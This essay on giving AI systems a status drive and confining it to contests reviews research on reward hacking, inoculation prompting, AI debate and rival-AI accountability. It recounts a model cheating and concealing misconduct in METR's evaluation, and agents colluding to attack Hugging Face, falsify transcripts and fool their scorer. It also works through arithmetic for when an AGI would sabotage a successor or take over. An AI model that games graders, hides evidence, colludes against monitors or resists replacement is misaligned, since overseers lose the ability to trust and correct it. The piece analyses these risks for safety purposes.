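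The models had a rule against lying, but the judges usually couldn't tell when a model broke it, so the training did little to enforce it.

### When cheating decides the score

A strictly judged test can still produce a score that nobody can interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds half the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours.

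METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. It normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a wide margin of error (13 to 11,400 hours) because several of the longest tasks then had no data.

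METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and it thinks, based on other evidence, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The spread between 11 and 270 hours therefore comes mostly from different ways of scoring the cheating. The spread also doesn't measure how inclined the model was to cheat in general, since METR believes the wording of the instructions affects how often it cheats.

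A judge who catches an entrant cheating can disqualify it, but still doesn't know how well it would have done honestly. This is a problem for a contest meant to direct ambition into useful work, because the organisers want to know who is good at the work.

METR also found that the model concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had told METR about incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. This partly reassured METR, because a company that notices and reports such incidents would probably notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer signs of misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

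OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the findings that OpenAI and outside researchers published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to achieve. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading messages and transcripts.

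OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject such answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

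The agents were apparently wrong about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the answers the agents already had would have earned full marks.

An AI model sorted the reasons that 100 agents wrote as they joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping fellow agents. Most gave more than one reason. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely, and the analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test.

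None of the categories involves beating other agents, and the test gave agents no reason to want to, since any number of them could succeed. The agents cooperated readily. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn more about the scorer, and the researchers saw no agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

But the agents were cooperating against the judge. The cooperative version of the design is supposed to be safer because entrants have no reason to harm one another, yet these agents did a great deal of harm to a company outside the test while working together. The boys at Robbers Cave also helped their own side most when they were fighting the other group.

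Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One continued anyway, noting "task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back, including one that refused to take part after deciding the activity was malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner for access, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulation. The researchers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

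By 12 July the agents had reached private database records and code repositories. Early that morning many of them stopped running, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, in what looked like small trials, but the researchers saw no sign that the agents had found a general way to fool the scorer. The agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, and they seldom wrote about deceiving people.

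An agent with an impossible task is in the position of a contestant who has already lost, and a stricter judge doesn't change that. Stricter judging makes a given cheat less likely to succeed, but it also makes information about the judge more valuable. The organisers could have given some credit to agents that correctly reported that their task could not be done, so that even agents that could not win had something to gain from honesty.

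### Does cheating spread beyond the contest?

Spillover among people can be immediate, as when a football defeat leads to violence at home the same evening. In a language model, spillover can happen through training, when a habit the model learns in one setting appears in others.

In November 2025, Anthropic studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the Anthropic researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learned to trick the scoring could also become deceptive and commit sabotage outside the programming tasks, though nobody had trained them to do so.

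Strict warnings against cheating made this worse. It helped to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable there. As *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) summarises the result, the model still learned to cheat in training, but this no longer led to wider misconduct.

This technique is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that it works by reducing how much the training has to change the model. If an instruction already makes the model behave badly, rewarding the bad behaviour teaches it little. Most of the behaviour then disappears when the instruction is removed. Instructions worked only if their meaning matched the behaviour, so an arbitrary phrase at the start of a task would not work.

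A companion paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches the mathematics. The more strongly an instruction brings out bad behaviour before training, the less training adds to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats 10 percent of the time and ordinary training raises this to 100 percent. With an instruction that permits cheating, the model might start at 70 percent, so training adds only 30 points. If half of that increase carries over when the instruction is absent, the model will then cheat 25 percent of the time.

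The same arithmetic applies to useful skills, which is a drawback. If training under the instruction also raises a useful skill from 20 to 80 percent, and only half of the increase carries over, the model ends up at 50 percent without the instruction. Designers want only the good lesson to carry over outside the contest. The programmers of a gated status drive would face a similar difficulty in confining pride in rank to contests without also confining pride in honesty.

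A poker player who bluffs all evening doesn't usually become a liar, because bluffing is part of the game and everyone playing has agreed to it. If an AGI learned in the same way, contest organisers would do well to permit any harmless tactic they couldn't prevent, because regularly rewarding entrants for breaking a rule might teach them to break rules in general. Organisers can't do the same for bribery or attacks on outsiders, which do harm even when permitted.

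Inoculation may also fail to remove the misconduct. *Inoculation Adapters* describes 2026 research in which several apparent cures, including inoculation, left it hidden. Instructions that resembled the original one in form could bring the bad behaviour back, even when their literal meaning was harmless or the opposite of the original's. A model might therefore behave well in most settings but misbehave in one that only looked like the contest.

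### Good conduct where nobody is grading

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a later experiment in which researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. But it behaved well in tests without a clear grader.

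Unlike the model in Anthropic's 2025 study, this one seems to have learned to pursue reward wherever it saw a chance. It cheated only when something seemed to be grading it, a limit that a designer might find encouraging. But it also cheated outside the environments where it had learned to do so, in new tests that had their own graders.

Such a limit would exclude very little for an AGI with a status drive, because nearly everyone it met could form an opinion of it. It could treat a dinner guest as a grader just as easily as it could a tournament judge.

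Good behaviour without a grader is also hard to interpret, because several motives can produce the same conduct. Suppose, to take an example from OpenAI's alignment blog, that researchers lead a model to believe the grader prefers one style of code, and the model starts writing in that style. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that the user would like that style too. OpenAI's solution is to make the grader's supposed preference conflict with another authority's, so that the model can't satisfy both.

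A similar test could help distinguish a wish to win from a wish for esteem. Researchers could offer an AGI a choice between winning a match that nobody would hear about and losing one that everyone would believe it had won. But an AGI that understood the test's purpose could choose whichever option made it look better.

### Giving agents a rank

In some experiments, researchers tell AI agents where they stand relative to others. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Barkett (2026) adapted a classic experiment on how people defer to those of higher status. Two language models separately rated how positive a film review was. Each then received its partner's status and rating, and could change its own rating.

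One test paired two copies of the same small model, GPT-4.1 nano. The instructions called one a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". The junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59 percent of trials, compared with 24 percent for the senior.

Status mattered less when one model was more capable. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of the two models in this part of the experiment, gave way in 78 percent of trials whichever status it had. The stronger model gave way in only 37 percent of trials when it was called senior. When the weaker model had the senior title, both gave way about 75 percent of the time, and the titles had no clear effect.

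Barkett warns that models seeking status could deceive people or resist correction. The experiment doesn't test this, because the instructions assigned the models their status and the models could do nothing to raise it. A model trained on many conversations between trainees and experts can imitate a trainee's deference without caring about its own position. The models were also small or old, and newer ones may respond to titles differently.

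A better test of rivalry lets an agent give something up to get ahead. *neuralFOMO* (2025) does this with eight models. Each model chooses among four ways of dividing points between itself and another model, then learns whether it is ahead or behind, and by how much. It can revise its choice then, and again after seeing what the other model chose. An agent that wants points should take the option that gives it the most. One that wants to rank higher might accept 5 points when its rival gets 2, instead of 6 points when its rival gets 8. The experiment found such envious behaviour in only some cases.

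That choice resembles the one in the French experiment, where students paid to take points from whoever ranked just above them. But a model can also pick the second option because it interprets the instructions as a game in which the aim is to beat the opponent. To tell the difference, researchers would have to test whether it made the same choice when nothing suggested a game.

Agents may also team up to win. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered competing agents secret tools for colluding. In explaining their choices, some agents cited better odds of winning, some acknowledged that the advantage was unfair, and some argued that others might get the same offer later. In one game, an agent disabled a rival that wasn't its partner and took an apple while the rival was out of action.

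*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate, even without secret tools, when they expected several rounds and when one player's gain wasn't simply another's loss. They did so instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The results depended on the model and the wording of the instructions, so they don't show a fixed disposition to cooperate.

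Whether such cooperation is good depends on who is left out of it. The same paper notes that in some markets, interaction between AI agents can push prices above what competition would produce. The sellers then benefit from competing less with one another, while their customers pay more.

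## Could rival AIs hold one another to the rules?

The science fiction writer David Brin proposes that people create many separate AIs and reward each for exposing the others' misdeeds. The rewards are meant to keep the AIs from colluding, so that none can cheat or seize power without a rival reporting it.

Brin wants AIs to be rivals because rivalry makes them accountable. He doesn't propose to give AIs a status drive or to satisfy one, and the contestants he imagines might compete only for computer memory. But if an AGI had a status drive, someone would have to catch it when it sought status outside the agreed contests, and human referees may not be able to.

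### Five arenas

The idea was originally about people. Brin's *Disputation Arenas* (2000) described science, democracy, the courts and markets as "accountability arenas". Scientists, politicians, litigants and business owners all want to win, and Brin doesn't expect that to change. Over generations, people adjusted the rules of each contest so that cheating helped less and better theories, policies and products won more often. He later added sport as a fifth arena.

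He compares the arenas to an immune system, which relies on huge numbers of cells that each detect something different. If one misses a threat, another may catch it, and the body needs no central plan of what a healthy body looks like. He thinks stubborn, suspicious people with large egos do the same job in a free society by pouncing on other people's mistakes.

Each arena works in two phases. Rivals first prepare separately, in laboratories, law offices or party meetings. Then an event such as a trial or an election brings them together to compete in public. Brin thought the internet was excellent for the first phase but hopeless for the second, so he proposed online debates that would last for months. Each side would publish its position and then restate its opponent's. A jury would disqualify anyone who couldn't do this accurately before the attacks began.

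Brin (2026) calls competition of this kind "the only method that ever tamed human predators", and suggests that AIs could use it on one another. But each of his arenas developed alongside a state or a league that could punish cheats, so it is hard to say how much of the taming the rivals did themselves. Brin would partly agree, since according to the Potomac Institute he holds that competition has brought benefits only when someone regulated it.

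### What the AIs would need

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin recommends pitting any dangerously clever AI against rivals that are just as clever and have an interest in stopping it. He says the AIs would have to be independent of one another, roughly equal, and rewarded for holding each other to account. He admits this would be difficult to set up.

He has little faith in the alternatives. People have preached good behaviour for thousands of years without much effect on the worst offenders, and he expects clever AIs to reinterpret any code of ethics, as lawyers do. He also doubts that a pause in AI research would hold. In *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, a book extract in Metro Silicon Valley, he recalls that biologists agreed in 1975 to suspend some genetic engineering. That worked because there were few laboratories and all were known, whereas some AI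 developers now work in secret. Secrecy is also a problem for his own plan, since an AI can't expose a rival it doesn't know about.

An AI must be a distinct individual before it can have rivals. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) summarises his Wired essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He wants the most powerful AIs to have separate identities, so that each has something to lose. The Wired essay suggests that each could keep a core part of itself in one identifiable piece of hardware. Most people, he says, instead picture an AI as a company's slave, a blob that spreads without limit, or a single ruler of everything.

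Registering each AI's identity would help people decide which one to blame, but it would do less to make the AIs independent of one another. A company can run thousands of copies of one program, and registering each copy under its own name wouldn't change its goals.

Brin suggests rewarding informers with memory, processing power or access to resources in the real world. These rewards would make the best informer larger and cleverer, which works against equality. To counter this, he would let an AI that has grown large and behaved well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones. He calls this part tricky and says that some AI will surely try to cheat, perhaps by flooding the world with offspring.

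The contest also needs someone to make the rules. Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, says that every competitive system soon fails without regulations, and he hopes that AIs will create "just barely enough overmind" to supervise themselves. He expects them to see why, since open competition produced far more discovery and wealth than any hierarchy, and also produced the AIs. They might even conclude from the apparently empty sky that most civilisations elsewhere chose hierarchy and stagnated.

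This argument could persuade an AI that valued discovery, but it gives an AI that valued its own supremacy much less reason to share power. Brin concedes that diverse rivals are inconvenient for anyone who already dominates.

### Will rivals inform on one another?

When readers object that AIs would conspire, Brin asks whether they assume so because they would do the same. This is a good question, but it does little to answer the objection. Even the publicity for his 2026 book, *AiLIEN MINDS*, describes AIs that "collude and manipulate for advantage" when people let them act on their own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also cooperated easily.

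His better answer is to reward informing, which has a precedent in markets. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began to guarantee immunity to the first company that reported a cartel before an investigation started. Companies that had fixed prices together now had to worry about who would confess first. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

A reward for informing has to exceed what an AI expects to gain by staying silent. Suppose two AIs hide each other's cheating and each gains 2 units of computing power a month. If the arrangement has a 90 percent chance of surviving each month, each AI can expect 2 / (1 − 0.9), or 20 units in all. A reward of 25 units would tempt either to inform. Larger rings are easier to break because they contain more possible informers and each member's share may be smaller.

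Now suppose the two AIs are copies that care only about their combined computing power. A copy that informs on the other earns 25 units, but this ends their arrangement and loses the pair 40, so neither will inform. Raising the reward to 45 would only lead them to stage a betrayal and keep the proceeds. The plan therefore depends on the AIs having different goals, which is hard to check.

The American constitution, one of Brin's favourite examples, has a similar weakness. James Madison wrote in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and expected Congress and the president to guard their powers against each other. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that this rivalry depends largely on different parties controlling the two branches. When one party controls both, its members in Congress have less reason to check the president, because the president's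 success helps them too.

AIs could also fail to report a fault because they don't see it. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that as language models became more capable, their mistakes became more alike, so rival AIs could miss the same faults.

Rewards for informing would also encourage false accusations. An AI that wanted rank would benefit from a rival's disgrace whether or not the rival deserved it. Organisers could fine an AI for false accusations, but they would first need to identify them.

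### When one contestant is stronger

Rough equality of strength matters most when an AI stops competing and starts to fight. Suppose four AIs each have a strength of 1, a fifth has a strength of 3, and the strengths of allies simply add up. The four can stop the fifth, by 4 to 3, if they all act together. But if the fifth persuades even one of them to join it, it wins by 4 to 3.

Brin hopes people would matter here and thinks competing AIs would want them as allies because, though slow and dull, they still control resources that could affect the outcome. People with a strength of 0.5 could decide a contest between equal sides, but they could not rescue the three remaining AIs in the example.

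Critics of Brin's idea argued in 2009 that it assumes the hardest part of the problem is already solved. His AIs compete vigorously but politely, which means something already stops them from destroying one another. If engineers knew how to build a reliable rule against force into an AI, they would have solved much of the problem the rivalry was meant to solve. An AI that was sure its values were right might also see no reason to tolerate the others.

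Przeworski's account of elections partly answers this objection. In it, parties accept election results without any built-in rule against force, because each expects to do better by waiting for the next election than by fighting. AIs might do the same while they are similar in strength, but nothing in the design keeps them that way. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* makes the related point that shame can get some cooperation from people of comparable power because they have a chance of catching one another.

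Even if rival AIs were equally matched, people might be unable to tell which was right. Brin expects clever AIs to fool us and relies on their rivals to warn us, but a person would then have two advisers far cleverer than she is, each accusing the other of lying.

### Debate as an engineered contest

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a game in which two AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The system learns by playing against a copy of itself.

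"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The argument now depends on how long the express service takes, which the judge can look up even if she knows little about travel.

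Irving and colleagues expect honesty to win because they think it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story because an opponent can refute it by finding one part that fails. Debate also lets the judge settle questions that she could never work through alone. Suppose one AI claims that a chess player can force a win within ten moves. If there are 30 choices at each of ten turns, checking everything would mean examining about 590 trillion lines of play. In a debate, each side plays the best moves it can find, and the judge looks at only the resulting line.

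They also put this in terms of computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory problems take to solve. A judge with limited time who hears from one adviser can settle problems whose answers have short proofs, a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

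In a first test, a program acted as the judge and had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw random pixels. When two debaters committed to different answers and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a liar could exploit the fact that real debaters aren't perfect. The liar presents a long argument with a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the argument fails. If the argument has 100 independent steps, each 99 percent likely to be right, every step looks sound on inspection, but the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 percent.

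Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate in 2025 that partly solves this problem. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. The estimator can express a general doubt by lowering its probabilities, so it no longer has to find the mistake. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than its opponent, provided the answer doesn't depend on tiny differences in those probabilities. Some important questions may not meet that condition.

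### How well judges do

Experiments with language models suggest that debate helps most when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue about short stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. Model judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. The judges could see which quotations were really from the story, so a debater could not win by inventing one. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found mixed results on other tasks, where the judges were weaker than the debaters but had the same information.

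Debate has also helped people judge disputed facts. Salman Rahman and colleagues reported in 2025 that people assessed claims about Covid-19 more accurately after hearing two opposing AIs than after hearing one. The gain varied with their existing beliefs, from up to 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views to only about 5 for sceptics.

The debaters may also respond to the judge's beliefs. When María Victoria Carro and colleagues let models choose a side in 2025, the models tended to pick the side the judge seemed likely to favour, even when it conflicted with a view they had stated earlier. They were more persuasive when they argued for their earlier view, which is encouraging for honesty. But the debater that spoke second had an advantage whatever the merits of its case.

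A wide gap in ability makes oversight much less reliable. Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how often a weaker system could successfully oversee one rated 400 Elo points higher, with a chain of intermediate systems allowed to help. The estimated success rate was 52 percent in a debate game, the highest of the four games they tried, but only about 10 percent when the task was to spot a hidden flaw in computer code.

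### Debaters who would rather not debate

The debaters in these experiments could do little except write arguments, so the results show whether judges can recognise the truth. They provide almost no evidence about whether a capable debater would keep to the rules if it had another way to win.

Byrnes expects that rival AIs wouldn't hold one another to the rules. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he relays the objection that if the prosecutor, the defender and the judge in a debate were all ruthless AGIs, all three would want to subvert the debate and escape onto the internet. The two sides have opposing interests only while the scoring works as designed. If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, two equally matched debaters can each expect 0.5, but if they seize control of the scoring together, each can get 1 every time.

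The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together to fool their scorer, and AIs in a debate could have a similar aim. They would have fewer opportunities in a sealed room like the one Cohen and colleagues designed for BoMAI, but they could still try to influence the person who lets them out.

The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue replies that the debaters need not be ruthless and might be helpful assistants that tend to flatter. The pessimist answers that the debate would then fail for a different reason. Such an AGI would want to make the judge feel helped rather than to win, so it would have little motive to press an objection that the judge didn't want to hear.

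An AGI with a status drive would at least want to win, and it would enjoy exposing a rival's lie in front of an audience. Brin's proposal and AI debate both depend on this behaviour. But the AGI would also enjoy the applause if the two AIs had arranged the lie beforehand.

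## Would a capable agent stay inside the contest?

If an AGI enjoys applause whether or not it is earned, only the risk that cheating will fail keeps it from cheating, and that risk shrinks as the AGI becomes more capable. The earlier comparison between keeping and breaking the rules shows roughly how quickly deterrence fails.

In that comparison, an honest contestant had an even chance of a win worth 10, and losing was worth 4, so complying was worth 7. Breaking the rules brought rank worth 20 if it worked and a penalty of 10 if it failed. With one chance in ten of success, it was worth −7. For an AGI that would succeed 95 percent of the time, it is worth

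0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 10 = 18.5

and complying is still worth only 7. The organisers could threaten a harsher penalty, but the AGI hardly ever expects to pay it.

| Chance that breaking the rules succeeds | Penalty needed to deter, if the unfair rank is worth 20 | Value at which unfair rank becomes tempting, if the penalty is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 160 |
| 50% | 6 | 24 |
| 95% | 240 | 7.9 |
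| 99% | 1,280 | 7.2 |

If the AGI places no value on rank gained unfairly, breaking the rules is worth −0.5 at a 95 percent chance of success and 0 even when success is certain, so the AGI complies. Punishment can keep a weak contestant honest whatever it values, but whether a very strong one follows the rules depends almost entirely on its values.

Greater ability also makes it easier to win honestly. If the AGI would win fairly 95 percent of the time, complying has an expected value of 9.7, while cheating for the same title, which is worth 10, has an expected value of 9. A very capable AGI therefore has little reason to cheat at a contest it expects to win, and the temptation to cheat comes from rank that the contest can't provide.

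### Paying an AGI to stay

Overseers might still be able to pay an AGI that they can no longer frighten. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest training AIs so that each extra unit of money or computing power matters less to them than the one before. Such an AI would take a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. People would have to offer far more to an AI that valued every unit equally. Forethought calculates that if that AI had a 50 percent chance of taking over, satisfying it would require more than half the universe's resources.

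Suppose a modest payment gives a risk-averse AI 90 percent of all the satisfaction it could get, and it is 99 percent sure that people will pay. Cooperating is then worth 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, which easily beats a 50 percent chance of taking over but not a 95 percent chance. Forethought accepts that the method would fail with AIs almost certain to succeed in a rebellion, but expects it to work on earlier ones.

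Organisers would find it harder to reward an AGI with status than with money. A title given for good behaviour impresses people only if they think the AGI won it. Computing power would be easier to offer, but it would satisfy the AGI's other wants and not its desire for rank.

In the discussion below *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes raises another problem with making an AI risk-averse. Suppose people offer an AI $500 for a plan to protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence. An AI that would rather have $500 for certain than gamble on a takeover might also prefer to give people a plan they will like but that won't work, rather than a sound plan they may reject. A defender of risk aversion suggested paying the AI later, but Byrnes doesn't see how that would help if people don't learn that the plan was bad until the superintelligence has killed them.

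Most contests don't have that difficulty. The judges of a mathematics competition will still be there next year, and they could hold back part of the prize until other mathematicians had checked the proof.

### When winning becomes too easy

A contest offers less to an entrant that always wins. Under the rating system described earlier, an AGI rated 400 points above its opponent gains 1.8 points for a win. With an 800-point lead, it gains only 0.2. Spectators probably lose interest too, so winning becomes less valuable while the rank available outside the contest stays just as attractive.

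Garry Kasparov retired from professional chess in 2005, when he had the highest rating in the world. He said he no longer had a real goal in the game and went into opposition politics in Russia. Magnus Carlsen gave up his world title in 2023 because he did not want to play another championship match, but he kept playing in other tournaments. Success can make a champion restless without making him want power, and Kasparov presumably had political reasons for going into politics.

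The organisers could make the contest harder by matching the AGI against others of similar strength, if they had any, or by setting it unsolved problems, which mathematics is unlikely to run out of. This would keep an agent that enjoyed the struggle busy for a very long time. It would be less satisfying to an agent that wanted to rank above others, because perhaps nobody else could attempt the problems, and few people could tell how impressive the solutions were.

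### Making people care about the contest

The value of winning depends on how much other people respect the contest, but the comparison treats it as fixed. The champion of an obscure competition can therefore gain status without winning again, by persuading people that the competition matters. The organisers of the Enhanced Games tried something similar when they offered a million dollars for beating ordinary swimming records.

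An AGI that was champion at proving theorems would benefit if newspapers covered theorem-proving, if schools taught more of it, or if people came to think a rival contest was silly. It could campaign for these changes without breaking a rule. The organisers decide how entrants may compete, but they have no obvious authority over what the public admires. The AGI would face no penalty for campaigning, so even a campaign with a small chance of success could be worthwhile.

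People often promote their favourite contests without doing harm. Chess players who visit schools want children to admire chess, and perhaps chess players too. An AGI could do the same openly, and organisers could require it to say whenever it was promoting its own contest. If the programmers had made it care only about the score, it would have no reason to campaign, but it would have the incentives described earlier to tamper with the score.

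The reply is weaker for an AGI that is much more persuasive than people. To stop it from changing public taste, overseers would have to restrict what it said to everyone, including people with no interest in the contest. Confining it to a contest was supposed to make such wide restrictions unnecessary.

### Keeping first place

Even an AGI whose first place is secure today might lose it to a newer system next year. In Przeworski's account of elections, losers accept defeat because they may win later. A human chess champion who loses her title can hope to win it back, but an AGI that loses to its successor probably can't unless someone upgrades it, because later systems will be stronger still.

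Suppose an ageing champion has a 10 percent chance of winning the next contest fairly. If winning is worth 10 and losing is worth nothing, because the champion will never win again, complying has an expected value of 1. Suppose it could instead sabotage its successor's training, with a 40 percent chance of success. If success is worth 20 and failure is worth −10, sabotage has an expected value of 2, so the champion would choose it even though it would probably fail.

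Organisers could fairly easily make losing less bad by letting retired systems keep their titles and compete against others of their own generation, as older tennis players do. If that raised the value of losing back to 4, complying would be worth 4.6, and sabotage would no longer be the better option.

The remedy assumes that an AGI could be content with having been the best. Byrnes notes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that Approval Reward, his proposed innate reward for being well thought of, also makes people want to impress someone in the future. Unlike pride in what it is doing now, this desire gives an agent a reason to protect its abilities and present goals. Honours for retired champions would also not be enough if sabotage were 95 percent likely to succeed, because sabotage would then be worth 18.5.

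### Praise and praiseworthiness

All these replies fail when an AGI can break the rules at almost no risk and wants what it would gain. But it might not want that gain, just as a player with Suits's rule-accepting attitude gets nothing she wanted from an illegal win. Whether an AGI could continue to place no value on unearned rank depends partly on what people want when they want admiration.

Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) distinguishes the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness, the desire to deserve praise whether or not anyone gives it. Smith thought people had both, and that they needed the love of praiseworthiness to want to be fit for society. Someone with only the love of praise would want to *seem* fit, and would learn to fake virtue and hide his vices.

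Smith thinks unearned praise can't satisfy anyone who reflects on it. A man who applauds us for something we didn't do "applauds not us, but another person". A wise man who gets credit for someone else's work feels bound to correct the mistake at once. He can also be content with good work that nobody will hear about, because he knows how people would regard him if they did. Smith says shame works the same way, and that murderers nobody suspected have sometimes confessed because they could not live with what they had done.

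He makes an exception for vain people, who he says enjoy false applause because they imagine themselves as their audience sees them. In the French experiment on status, about a third of the students who could buy points they hadn't earned did so at least once, so plenty of ordinary people seem to give unearned rank some value.

Smith also says that people who habitually do disgraceful things hardly feel the disgrace. If an AGI's shame faded in the same way, it might at first place no value on unearned rank but later come to enjoy it. This change might take years in a person, but an AGI could enter thousands of contests in a week and so might change much faster.

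An AGI motivated by love of praiseworthiness wouldn't cheat for a title, but it might go to great lengths to clear its name if the judges wrongly disqualified it for cheating. Smith observes that undeserved blame hurts good people far more than undeserved praise pleases them.

Smith and Byrnes disagree about how the desire to be admirable relates to the desire for praise. Smith thinks we want to be admirable because we admire others, and that much of our love of praise comes from wanting confirmation that we deserve it. Byrnes traces both pride and the desire for prestige to Approval Reward. If Smith is right that the desires are largely independent, programmers may have a better chance of building one without the other. But his account describes people as he saw them and doesn't specify a reward function.

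### What shame adds to the comparison

An AGI could also place some value on unearned rank but feel ashamed of getting it. Let *c* be the cost of that shame, which the AGI bears whether or not anyone finds out. Breaking the rules is then worth

*sV* − (1 − *s*)*K* − *c*

where, as before, *s* is the chance of success, *V* the value of the unfair rank and *K* the penalty for failure. The penalty matters less as the AGI becomes more capable, because it expects to escape it. The shame doesn't fade in this way, since the AGI always knows what it has done. At a 95 percent chance of success, a shame of 12 is enough to deter an AGI tempted by rank worth 20. It isn't enough if the rank is worth 40.

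Byrnes gives an example of such shame in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and would love to have Hugh's approval. Alex could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. The trick would please the real Hugh later, but the Hugh in Alex's imagination is appalled as soon as Alex considers it. Alex therefore dislikes the plan even if he is sure it would work. Byrnes adds that other motives could still outweigh this one, which suggests that shame counts against the trick without removing its value to Alex.

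### Pride under extreme power

Alex lives among people who might find him out. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether pride like Alex's would last in an agent far more powerful than everyone around it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents both sides as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist points to Byrnes's own honesty as well as to the superintelligence that would brainwash people into adoring it. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed, and he can imagine this because it might happen. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could conceivably expose, and then nothing would stop it from telling them.

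The optimist points out that Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public if he's confident he's right, even though he knows it will annoy them. If he mainly feared disapproval, the disagreement would worry him more. He seems to care about being honest and correct, and to fear failing at it.

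This makes it plausible that pride and fear of exposure are different motives. It doesn't show that the pride would survive without the fear, because Byrnes has always lived among people who could catch him. The pessimist similarly says that people start behaving badly when they are cut off from others or have unchecked power over them.

The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, saying he stayed fairly sane and humble during about thirty years as prime minister of Singapore. Lee is a poor test because he had to win elections and his small country depended on trade with stronger ones. His government also detained opponents without trial, and he sued several critics for defamation.

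A more promising suggestion is that people's need for occasional checks depends on some setting in the brain, which programmers could change in an AGI. The pessimist doubts this because he thinks any learned sense of honesty will drift as the world changes unless experience keeps correcting it. Byrnes concludes that some pride can withstand extreme differences in power, but only if an AGI acquires it in the right way, which he says is "not automatic".

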